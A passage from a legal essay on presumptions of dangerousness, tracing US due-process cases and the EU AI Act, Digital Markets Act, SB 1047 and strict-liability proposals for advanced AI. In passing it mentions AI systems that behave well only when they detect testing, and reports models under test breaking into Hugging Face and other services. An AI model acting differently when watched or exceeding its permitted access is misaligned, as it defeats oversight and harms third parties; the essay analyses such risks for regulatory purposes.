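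In both cases the patient could in principle prove that he was safe, so neither involved a conclusive presumption. The leading decision against conclusive presumptions, *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973), concerned college fees. Connecticut charged nonresidents more and treated a student who had applied from another state as a nonresident throughout her studies. Margaret Kline had moved to Connecticut, registered to vote there and obtained a local driver's license, but she could not use this evidence under state law. The Court held that a state violates due process if it relies on a permanent, irrebuttable presumption that is not "necessarily or universally true" when it has a reasonable way to find out the truth.

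Taken literally, that test would invalidate much of the law. A minimum driving age of 16 conclusively presumes that every 15-year-old is an unsafe driver, which is not universally true, and a state could easily give 15-year-olds a driving test. The Court retreated two years later in *Weinberger v. Salfi*. Congress had denied certain survivors' benefits to people married for less than nine months, to discourage sham marriages to the dying. Concetta Salfi's husband seemed healthy at their wedding but died within six months. The justices upheld the rule against her because Congress could reasonably have thought that it would prevent abuse and investigating each marriage would cost too much.

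In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Company* (1976), mine operators challenged a conclusive presumption that a miner with an advanced form of black lung disease was totally disabled. The Court treated the presumption as a decision to compensate every miner with that form of the disease, whether or not he could still work. Congress could have required this directly, so its use of the word "presumption" did not make the law invalid.

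A manufacturer that challenges a conclusive presumption about its product will therefore probably lose, unless the rule is irrational or infringes some other right. Detained people have more protection because courts scrutinize restrictions on physical liberty more closely than financial burdens. Courts scrutinize racial classifications most closely of all, so a government could not save an order like DeWitt's by admitting that it allowed no exceptions.

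### When a fixed rule makes sense

The argument for a fixed rule is that individual assessments also cost money and produce errors. Suppose a regulator can either ban all 1,000 products of some type, 50 of which are dangerous, or test each one. Banning a safe product costs $1 million, and releasing a dangerous one costs $200 million. The test costs $500,000 per product. It fails 10 percent of the safe products and passes 10 percent of the dangerous ones.

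Banning everything costs $950 million, because 950 of the products are safe. Testing costs about $1.6 billion: $500 million for the tests, $95 million for the 95 safe products that fail, and $1 billion for the five dangerous ones that pass. The ban is therefore cheaper. If each dangerous product that passed caused only $20 million in harm, testing would cost $695 million and the regulator should test. A conclusive presumption is most defensible when a missed danger is very costly, the available test is inaccurate or expensive, and the restriction does little damage.

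If no evidence can defeat a presumption of dangerousness, the legislature should present it as a rule instead of a presumption. Connecticut did this with its public register of sex offenders, which listed people because of their convictions. The state's website said that officials had not determined whether anyone on it was currently dangerous. In *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a man on the register had no right to a hearing on whether he was dangerous, because the answer would not have affected his listing.

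Skeptics may see this as a trick, since most people who look up a neighbor on the register will assume that he is dangerous. The disclaimer at least makes clear that the dispute is over the rule itself. Opponents can ask whether the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the legislature has to answer. By contrast, an official who claims to have found that someone is dangerous seems to be reporting a fact, and others may rely on it in decisions about jobs or custody. The FDA was candid in this respect when it banned Red No. 3 without claiming that the dye endangers people.

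### Keeping a presumption open to evidence

If the law promises a chance of rebuttal, the simplest safeguard is for officials to say in advance what evidence would rebut the presumption. Yudkowsky notes that scientists write down their predictions before an experiment for a similar reason. The probability formula can show when that promise is empty. Suppose an agency thinks 20 percent of some class of devices are dangerous and expects 80 percent to pass a test. If failing would raise the probability that a device is dangerous to 60 percent, then passing must reduce it to 10 percent. If passing would leave the agency's estimate at 20 percent, failing would too, and the agency has no reason to require the test.

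An agency can specify what kind of evidence would rebut a presumption and still require more of it than a company can produce. For example, it could require three million trials without harm from a company that can run only 300. The agency should therefore also explain how someone could obtain the evidence, or admit that the presumption is conclusive in practice.

Periodic review addresses changes in the danger itself. A Massachusetts court held in 1845, in a case brought by the patient Josiah Oakes, that the insane could be restrained only as long as necessary. Steadman points out that the same principle could justify indefinite detention, because dangerousness has no fixed duration. A person's conviction, their ancestry and the result of an old rat study will be the same every year, so a useful review has to consider things that can change, such as current behavior, age, new research and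 new safety measures. The authority should have to say which of these it considered and why they did not change the outcome.

An expiry date goes further because the restriction ends unless someone renews it, so the authority must give reasons for keeping it instead of leaving it in place by default. The date should depend on how fast evidence can accumulate. If a company can run 300 realistic trials a year, the rule of three means it needs about ten years to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. A two-year expiry date would force the regulator to renew or lift the restriction with little more evidence than before. Legislatures can also renew expiring laws out of habit, so the date is of little use unless renewal requires new findings.

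None of these measures shows how many restricted people or products are harmless. The authority can find out only by releasing some of them. It could choose a random sample of low-risk patients, move them to less secure conditions and record what happens. Random choice matters because officials who select the most promising patients will learn little about the rest. If 20 percent of the group would commit an assault, a sample of 100 would usually include between 12 and 28 people who did, a range narrow enough to refute a claim that most of the group is dangerous.

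The authority must also separate failures that show danger from those that don't. Medical Xpress' *Conditional release programs often work for criminally insane* (2018) reports that people released under supervision after insanity verdicts typically went back to a hospital or jail because their mental health had declined or they had broken a condition of release, such as a ban on alcohol, and not because they had committed a crime. Some of these returns may have prevented violence, but a program that records every one as proof of danger will again hide its false positives. A trial can also understate danger if its subjects behave well only while someone is watching. AI systems that can tell when they are being tested pose the same problem.

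Trial releases impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and some patients in New York assaulted others after their transfer. A government can defend that risk if the group is small, supervision is close and the likely injuries are limited, but not when a single failure might kill thousands. In that case it can still test separate steps toward the harm, if it has said beforehand which results would count in the product's favor.

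## The EU AI Act's presumptions of risk

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a large AI model can know at least roughly which results would count in its favor. The Act presumes that a model trained with a very large amount of computation has the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the developer can contest this with test scores. The Act also treats software for certain listed uses, such as hiring, as high-risk, but lets the developer conclude that its product is an exception.

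### From computation to systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The Act puts extra duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the model, if the model has "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of this risk, including making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, problems in controlling autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. Discrimination by software has already been observed, but as far as the public knows, no one has carried out a mass killing with a weapon that a model helped to design, and experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

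According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the Act as of July 27, 2026, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need almost four months to reach that number.

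The law therefore infers capability from computation, and systemic risk from capability. Developers can check the first inference by testing a model and comparing it with others, but the second is much harder to check. The Act defines a systemic risk partly by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on health, safety, rights or society, so the harm doesn't have to have happened, and the Act doesn't specify how probable it must be. Even if a provider could show that the probability of a catastrophe was one in a billion, it could not know in advance whether that was low enough. Pesticide manufacturers had the same problem under the EPA's old presumption.

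### How a provider contests the presumption

The procedure can start before the model exists. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total training computation before they begin the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, stating the estimate to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total, because later training of the same model also counts. A model planned at 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations would exceed the threshold if the company later used another 6 × 10²³ to improve it.

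Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, because of its specific characteristics, its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The Commission then accepts or rejects these arguments. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision, let the provider respond and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons.

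The provider's duties apply while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the underlying facts change substantially. The main duties are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties burden providers much less than a ban would, so the Act can reasonably impose them on weaker evidence under the error-cost reasoning.

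The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, a year later. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

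It is unclear whether any provider has rebutted the presumption. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but doesn't require it to publish decisions that exclude a model from the list. A successful rebuttal could leave no public trace except the model's absence from the list, so outsiders might not know that the model had ever crossed the threshold.

### Capabilities count, safeguards don't

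A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act ties systemic risk to these capabilities, so a model without them falls outside the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission wants to see actual or forecast results on benchmarks, which are standardized tests for comparing models. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's size, its training data and methods, the tools it will use and how much text it can handle at once.

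Under the guidelines, the provider bears "the burden of adducing evidence" that the presumption should not apply. That phrase could mean only a burden of production, but Article 52 requires the Commission to reject the provider's arguments if they are not substantiated and the provider fails to "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk. The provider therefore apparently bears the burden of persuasion too, which Morgan thought should fall on the party facing a presumption.

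In principle, the Act allows a provider to argue instead that its model presents no systemic risk even though it is as capable as the leading ones. But the Commission refuses to count safeguards that the provider has added or plans to add. If a company installs a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, the Commission will treat the filter as part of the company's duty to reduce the risk and will still classify the model as presenting systemic risk.

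This makes sense because if the filter took the model out of the class, the company would no longer have the Act's duty to keep the filter working or to test whether people can get around it. Under American bail law, a judge considers whether any conditions of release would make the defendant safe enough, and can enforce those conditions after the release. Taking a model out of the class, however, would remove the main source of its conditions.

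The refusal leaves the provider of a capable model with very few arguments. The provider might argue that few people will use the model, or that some unusual feature prevents harm without being a safeguard, but the guidelines give no example of such an argument succeeding. The presumption that a highly capable model is dangerous may therefore be close to conclusive in practice. Pointing out that no model of this kind has ever caused a catastrophe would not help, because the harm only has to be reasonably foreseeable.

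The distinction between a capability and a safeguard is also not always clear. A company might leave research on dangerous viruses out of its training data so that the model never learns it. This might be a safeguard, but the guidelines also list data curation among the facts that bear on capability. A model that matched the most advanced models in everything except virology would probably still have high-impact capabilities overall. If its general scores were lower too, the missing data would be one more reason to believe those scores.

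### A model just above the threshold

Suppose that a company plans a model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and will train it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation as

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.08 × 10²⁵

The company's model is 8 percent over the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission. Suppose also that the leading models used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 46 times as many as the company's model, and score between 80 and 90 percent on a set of difficult tests. The company has trained several smaller versions of its model and extrapolates from them that the finished model will score 45 percent on the same tests.

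This company has a strong case. The European Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and 8 percent is a small margin. The forecast scores are also far below those of the leading models on tests that anyone can repeat. If the company expected a score of 82 percent, its argument would probably fail despite the small margin, because the model would match some of the most advanced ones. With a forecast of 70 percent, the outcome would be uncertain, since the guidelines don't specify which tests matter most or how large the gap must be.

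The company can rebut the presumption without addressing the probability of a disaster, because the Act presumes a capability, which can be measured, instead of a future harm. A company can usually find out whether its model is less capable than its competitors', whereas OSHA asked industry to prove a safe dose of benzene that the agency believed nobody could find.

A drawback of this test is that it is relative. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve, so a model can drop out of the leading group without losing any of its ability to help someone make a weapon. The 10²⁵ threshold, by contrast, is fixed. As companies train more models above it, the presumption will cover more models that are far behind the leading ones, unless the Commission raises the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to update it when necessary to reflect the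 state of the art, but the text of July 2026 still has the original number.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also put a model in the systemic-risk class by its own decision, even if training used less computation than the threshold. This route has a different procedure from the presumption. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* includes among the relevant criteria the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation.

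| | Presumption from computation | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Training that exceeds, or will exceed, 10²⁵ operations | The Commission's own initiative or an alert from its scientific panel |
| When the provider may seek a way out | With its notification | At the earliest six months after the decision |
| What the provider must offer | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk | "Objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision |
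| When the duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the provider learns of the decision |

If the Commission keeps the designation after reassessing it, the provider can ask again six months later. This is a form of periodic review, which keeps a presumption open to evidence, although the provider has to ask for it and the Commission decides whether to reassess. Because the request must give *new* reasons, the provider can't use an argument it could have made at the start. A fall in the model's ranking would presumably count as new, and research that ruled out one of the feared routes to harm might too.

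Article 52 gives this right only to providers of designated models. A company whose argument is rejected at notification has no express right to reassessment, even if its model later falls far behind others. This matters most when the company notified before training and could offer only forecasts. If the Commission distrusts a forecast of 45 percent and the finished model scores 45 percent, the company now has the evidence it lacked, but Article 52 sets out no procedure for submitting it. The Commission could agree to reassess the model, but an express right for both groups of companies would be safer.

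Even after a provider rebuts the presumption, the Commission can still designate the model. It can also reverse its acceptance of the rebuttal if it learns that the provider gave substantially incomplete or misleading information. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission may designate the model and fine the provider, whose duties then date from when the model met the condition.

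### The same words in the Digital Markets Act

The EU legislature had used nearly the same language two years earlier in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law about large online platforms. The DMA puts special obligations on "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if the company passes size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", it is not a gatekeeper.

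ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, passed the thresholds. It had 125 million users in the EU in 2022. Its European revenue was too low, but its worldwide market value exceeded the alternative threshold of €75 billion. ByteDance argued that most of this value came from China and that TikTok's users also used rival services. The Commission rejected these arguments in September 2023 without opening a market investigation, the DMA's procedure for examining a rebuttal in depth, and ByteDance sued.

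The General Court (2024) ruled against the company in *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23), holding that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is open to question. Raising doubts isn't enough, but the company does not have to refute the presumption conclusively. On ByteDance's market value, Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* reports that the judges thought the Commission had been wrong to dismiss low European revenue as irrelevant. ByteDance still lost on this point because it had not shown that it could not use its Chinese wealth to strengthen its position in Europe.

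In the same judgment, the General Court also refused to read the DMA in a way that would make a presumption irrebuttable in practice, because the legislature had made it rebuttable. The DMA presumes that a company's position is entrenched if it has passed the user thresholds for three years. Read literally, the law's preamble seemed to allow only evidence about the number of years the company had passed them, which was the same fact that triggered the presumption. The court also let companies use evidence that they can't express in figures, as long as it relates directly to the presumption.

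An AI provider could use this reasoning if the Commission ever treated the amount of computation as the only evidence of capability. It could also try to extend the reasoning to the inference from capability to risk, arguing that the Commission has made Article 52 meaningless for highly capable models if no obtainable evidence could ever show that such a model presents no systemic risk. This extension is far from certain to succeed. The Commission could answer that providers can still use Article 52 to rebut the presumption of capability, and that the ByteDance judges were discussing which kinds of evidence a company may submit, not how much is enough.

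ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. On October 15, 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended that it dismiss the appeal. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reports that the judges should rule in the coming months and that they follow such opinions in about four out of five cases. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Biondi kept the General Court's standard but restated it to require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He added that when a company meets the standard, the Commission must open a market investigation instead of simply rejecting the arguments.

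This standard is strict, but some companies have met or exceeded it. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright. After market investigations, it also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or three Microsoft services, including the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. The hardest step under the DMA seems to be getting an investigation, since Wolters Kluwer reported at the time of the appeal hearing in May 2026 that every company that had reached that stage had avoided designation for the service in question, though Opera, a competitor, was challenging the result for Microsoft.

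How far the ByteDance standard applies to AI depends partly on the word "manifestly". The DMA requires arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the General Court relied on that word together with "exceptionally" to conclude that the standard was high. Article 52 of the AI Act contains "exceptionally" but not "manifestly". In its guidelines, the Commission nevertheless says that it will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of capability. A provider could argue in court that the legislature left the word out on purpose. The Commission could reply that Article 52 requires the provider to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which sounds at least as demanding.

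The AI Act also has no counterpart to the DMA's market investigation. On Biondi's reading of the DMA, evidence that raises serious doubt about the presumption without settling the matter could lead to an investigation if the arguments were compelling enough. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the Commission must accept or reject the provider's arguments, and the article sets out no stage for testing the model further. This is odd, because an AI model is much easier to test than a company's position in the market.

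Schrepel reports that, on Biondi's reading, a company must also submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification and may not add any later. Gatekeepers can describe a business that already exists. But if courts applied the same rule to Article 52, an AI provider that notified before training could never rely on the finished model's test results.

### Listed high-risk systems

The Act classifies systems as high-risk based on the uses listed in its annex, such as hiring and policing, rather than on a model's general capabilities. Article 6(3) makes that classification rebuttable by exempting a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

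The article lists four situations in which this may be true: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Converting job applications into a standard file format is a narrow procedural task, but ranking the applicants is not, because the ranking can influence who gets an interview.

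The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health, finances or behavior. The company can't argue that its profiling is accurate or harmless, so the otherwise rebuttable presumption of risk is conclusive for these systems. This excludes many of the systems that people worry about most, because much hiring and policing software exists to evaluate individuals.

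The Commission judges rebuttals under Article 52, but under Article 6(3) the provider judges its own. The provider has to document its assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can later examine the system and disagree. But a system may be on the market for a long time before an authority looks at it, so a weak argument can succeed because nobody has checked it. Self-assessment therefore errs in the opposite direction from an unfalsifiable presumption, letting safe products escape the rules easily but also letting some dangerous ones escape.

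Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, use the term "risk hacking" for the possibility that companies may choose measurements that put their systems in a lower class. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity but doesn't explain how to measure or combine them. The probability also depends on which event is measured. Suppose that a hiring program wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 10,000 because of a disability. For any one applicant, the probability is 0.01 percent. If 200,000 people apply, the program will wrongly reject about 20 of them, and the probability of at least one such rejection is practically 100 percent. A company that wants the exemption has a reason to report the probability for a single applicant.

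Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity first when it classifies risks, which would make it harder for companies to dismiss a grave harm as improbable. Companies could still disagree about how severe a given violation of rights is. As adopted in 2024, the Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on classification by February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Such examples would help with ordinary products like the file converter, but they would not replace a method for measuring risk. Gasiola and colleagues noted in August 2026 that the Commission had still not provided such a method.

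### Presumptions after the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also contains presumptions that can apply to AI, since it treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court must presume the defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

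They solve a different problem from Article 51. If a medical program gives a patient the wrong dose, the court knows that the harm is real and only has to find out why it happened. Nobody can use the directive to restrict a product that has not yet hurt anyone. The prospect of being sued may still make companies more careful, but it works poorly for a catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed what the company can pay.

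## Proposals to presume that advanced AI is dangerous

Under the AI Act, a company can sell a highly capable model if it accepts extra duties. Some scholars and campaigners want the law to treat such a model as dangerous, or even illegal, until its developer shows otherwise. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would presume that highly capable, general and autonomous AI systems are abnormally dangerous. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, though the essay gives his own views. The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue for "unlawfulness by default" in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Early drafts of Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put safety duties on developers of very large models unless they could rule out hazardous capabilities.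 Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. A stronger version of their argument would require developers to prove that their systems are safe.

| Proposal | Basic fact | Presumed fact | What would rebut it | If rebuttal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's liability rule | The system is highly capable, general and autonomous | It is abnormally dangerous | An approved safety case | The developer pays for any harm, even if it was careful |
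| Malgieri and Pasquale | The AI is high-risk | Its use is unlawful | Proof that it is secure, fair, accurate, appropriate and correctable | No license |
| Early drafts of SB 1047 | Training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or the model performs as well as one that did | It may have a hazardous capability | Grounds for reasonably excluding that possibility | Safety duties, including the ability to shut the model down |
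| Burden reversal in international law | There is some evidence of a grave or irreversible threat | The activity is harmful | Evidence that it is safe | The state must prevent or restrict it |

### Aguirre's safety case

Aguirre's basic fact has three parts, and a system must meet all three to trigger the presumption. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks with little human oversight, strongly general if it can do many things its developers did not train it for, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but does only one thing.

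A developer can avoid the presumption by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it used little computation. It can also accept that the system is powerful, general and autonomous but argue that it is safe anyway. This requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An agency, or an auditor with credentials from an agency, would have to approve the safety case, which could contain a mathematical proof or a risk analysis that finds "a negligible level of expected harm".

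A developer that rebuts the presumption is liable under the ordinary rules for harm it causes carelessly. If it fails, it may still build the system, but it must pay for any harm, and executives who were grossly negligent could be personally liable. The suppliers and operators involved would share responsibility, so an injured person could recover the full amount from any of them.

Aguirre combines this with a stricter licensing scheme. For a system with all three properties, a national authority would have to approve a safety plan before training and a safety case before release. Models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, would be illegal until countries agreed to raise the limits. Developers could not use a safety case to get an exemption, so this part of the scheme is a conclusive presumption.

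Developers could use the exemptions for weak, narrow and passive systems without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because people can test for those properties. Proving that a highly capable system is safe would be much harder, partly because Aguirre gives no figure for "negligible". If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a one-in-a-million probability means an expected loss of $10 million, and a one-in-a-billion probability means $10,000. A developer would need to know which of these probabilities an agency would accept.

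Aguirre also calls superhuman general AI "inherently uncontrollable". An official who agreed would have no reason to read a safety case for such a system. Aguirre allows in a note that a system built by different methods might have mathematically provable safety properties, which makes the presumption rebuttable in theory. For systems built by current methods, however, the presumption could become unfalsifiable unless the agency said beforehand what evidence of control it would accept.

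### Unlawful until justified

Malgieri and Pasquale are less concerned with extinction than with software that already makes decisions about people. They start from European data protection law, under which a company may process personal data only if it has a legal basis and can show that it follows the rules. They would extend this approach to high-risk AI by requiring a license. The developer would have to prove before deployment that its product was secure, nondiscriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable.

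Their presumption has a stronger factual basis than one about extinction, because such software has a record of failure. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used from 2017. It had done well in internal tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. The same paper describes a system in Toronto that left beaches open on 64 percent of the days when the water was unsafe, although its developer had claimed 90 percent accuracy.

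These failures also suggest what a good rebuttal would contain. The maker of a sepsis tool could test it at hospitals that had no part in developing it and report how many cases it missed. But a company can't prove that a product is "appropriate" with test data alone, because people can agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether software should rank job applicants at all. The licensing agency would have to state its policy on such uses in advance. Otherwise it could reject an accurate product without saying what would have satisfied it.

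### The exemption that California dropped

The early drafts of SB 1047 came closer to a presumption about catastrophe. A developer avoided most of the bill's duties if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties or carrying out cyberattacks that could cause $500 million in damage. In doing so, the developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for what others might do to the model after its release.

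California's drafts gave developers one practical way to rebut the presumption, which was to show that a new model was no more capable than an existing model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had an exemption. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a provider can rebut the presumption if its model has fallen behind them. California would have compared it with models already considered harmless, which is a better measure of danger but offered little to a developer whose model was the first of its kind.

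Critics objected that the drafts required a developer to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury even though no developer could foresee every later modification. Legislators removed the exemption before the bill reached the governor. They had also limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which spared many of the smaller developers who would have wanted an exemption. The final version required covered developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Reasonable care requires less when a model is less dangerous, so a separate exemption would probably have caused more problems than it solved.

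Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. In his veto message, reproduced by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, he objected mainly to the use of computation as the basic fact. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones, while the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is a fair criticism, but if small models can also be dangerous, that is a reason to add another trigger to the bill rather than exempt the largest models. Newsom said that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but that its rules had to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

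### The argument from international law

Druzin and colleagues argue from the precautionary principle and the right to life in human rights law that states have a duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists do not agree on its probability. They say the risk is generally agreed to be "non-zero", and cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

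A probability above zero can't be enough by itself, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil carries no risk. The survey is better evidence. According to Druzin and colleagues, the same respondents put the odds of an extinction-level catastrophe from AI at 10 percent or higher. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such estimates are guesses applies here too. The argument would be stronger if it relied on evidence for the steps that lead to a disaster, as the Council of the EU did in *Pfizer*.

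Even if states have this duty, developers don't necessarily have to prove their systems safe. A government might meet its obligation by paying for its own tests or by requiring companies to report accidents. To argue that developers bear the burden of proof, a lawyer would need the stronger reading of precaution, whose best-known judicial source is a dissent by Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice.

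In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case against France, which was about to resume nuclear tests under atolls in the South Pacific. The majority refused because the original case, from 1974, had concerned tests in the atmosphere. Judge Weeramantry dissented and would have considered the environmental question. He reasoned that the country planning the tests held most of the information about their effects, so the law could not protect the environment unless that country had to show that the tests were safe.

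This dissent is weak authority for a rule about AI. The court declined to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills* 15 years later. Weeramantry also thought New Zealand had already produced enough evidence to require an answer, so he was not proposing that a bare allegation should shift the burden. Under the reasoning in *Tot*, the fact that AI companies know more about their models than any government does can't alone justify presuming danger.

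### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Aguirre borrows the phrase "abnormally dangerous" from the law of accidents. An injured person normally has to prove negligence, or a failure to take reasonable care. For a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, the defendant is liable however careful it was. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, reserves this strict liability for activities that are not in common use and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

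Strict liability differs from a presumption of danger. Under a presumption, a court accepts something as true before anyone has proved it, which can justify restricting an activity that has never hurt anyone. Strict liability applies only after someone is hurt, and the injured person must still prove that the activity caused the injury. The defendant cannot avoid liability by proving that it was careful. Aguirre's proposal combines the two by presuming that a system belongs in the abnormally dangerous class and then applying strict liability to it.

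Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity covers only the kinds of harm that make the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a fur farm, and they killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability because people consider blasting dangerous for its flying debris and vibrations, not for its effect on nervous mink. By the same reasoning, a court that called a model abnormally dangerous because it might help someone make a weapon would not apply strict liability when the model gave bad tax advice.

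Courts also ask whether care would have been enough to prevent the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railroad tank car near Chicago. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, held that the manufacturer that shipped it was not strictly liable, because careful handling and maintenance can prevent such leaks. Aguirre cites the transport of hazardous materials as a precedent for strict liability, but given this decision, the precedent is less settled than he suggests.

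*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that the law should class the most capable models as abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous" in older usage. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, wrote it after AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and at least three other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible. He argues that models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards will always be imperfect, so some risk remains even when a company is careful. Strict liability would make companies pay for that risk, and jurors would not have to study current research to decide what reasonable care required.

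The break-ins are evidence of actual harm, which most arguments about advanced AI lack, but they fit the legal test less well. By Porcaro's own account, OpenAI ran the model with few safeguards. If better safeguards would have prevented the break-ins, the case looks more like the leaking tank car than like dynamite, and an ordinary negligence claim might succeed. He also acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, not stolen data, and says that his proposal does not address fears about human extinction.

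Gabriel Weil, another law professor, does address those fears in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would apply strict liability only to advanced systems whose capabilities their developers can't reliably predict or control, and he presents this as a step courts could take rather than as settled law. He also thinks strict liability would not be enough by itself, because no company can pay for the worst disasters.

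Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would remove the risk, although society would gain a net $8 billion. The company would face no liability at all for a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

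Weil therefore proposes compulsory insurance and extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a company's conduct creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1-in-10 chance of an accident that causes $10 million in harm. To make the company bear the risk of disaster, a court would have to add $10 billion in damages whenever the smaller accident happened. This is 1,000 times the actual harm, while the U.S. Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the harm. Because the extra damages are based on a hypothetical disaster, the court would also have to estimate its probability. Ordinary strict liability requires no such estimate, since the court measures an injury that has already happened.

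### When a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban

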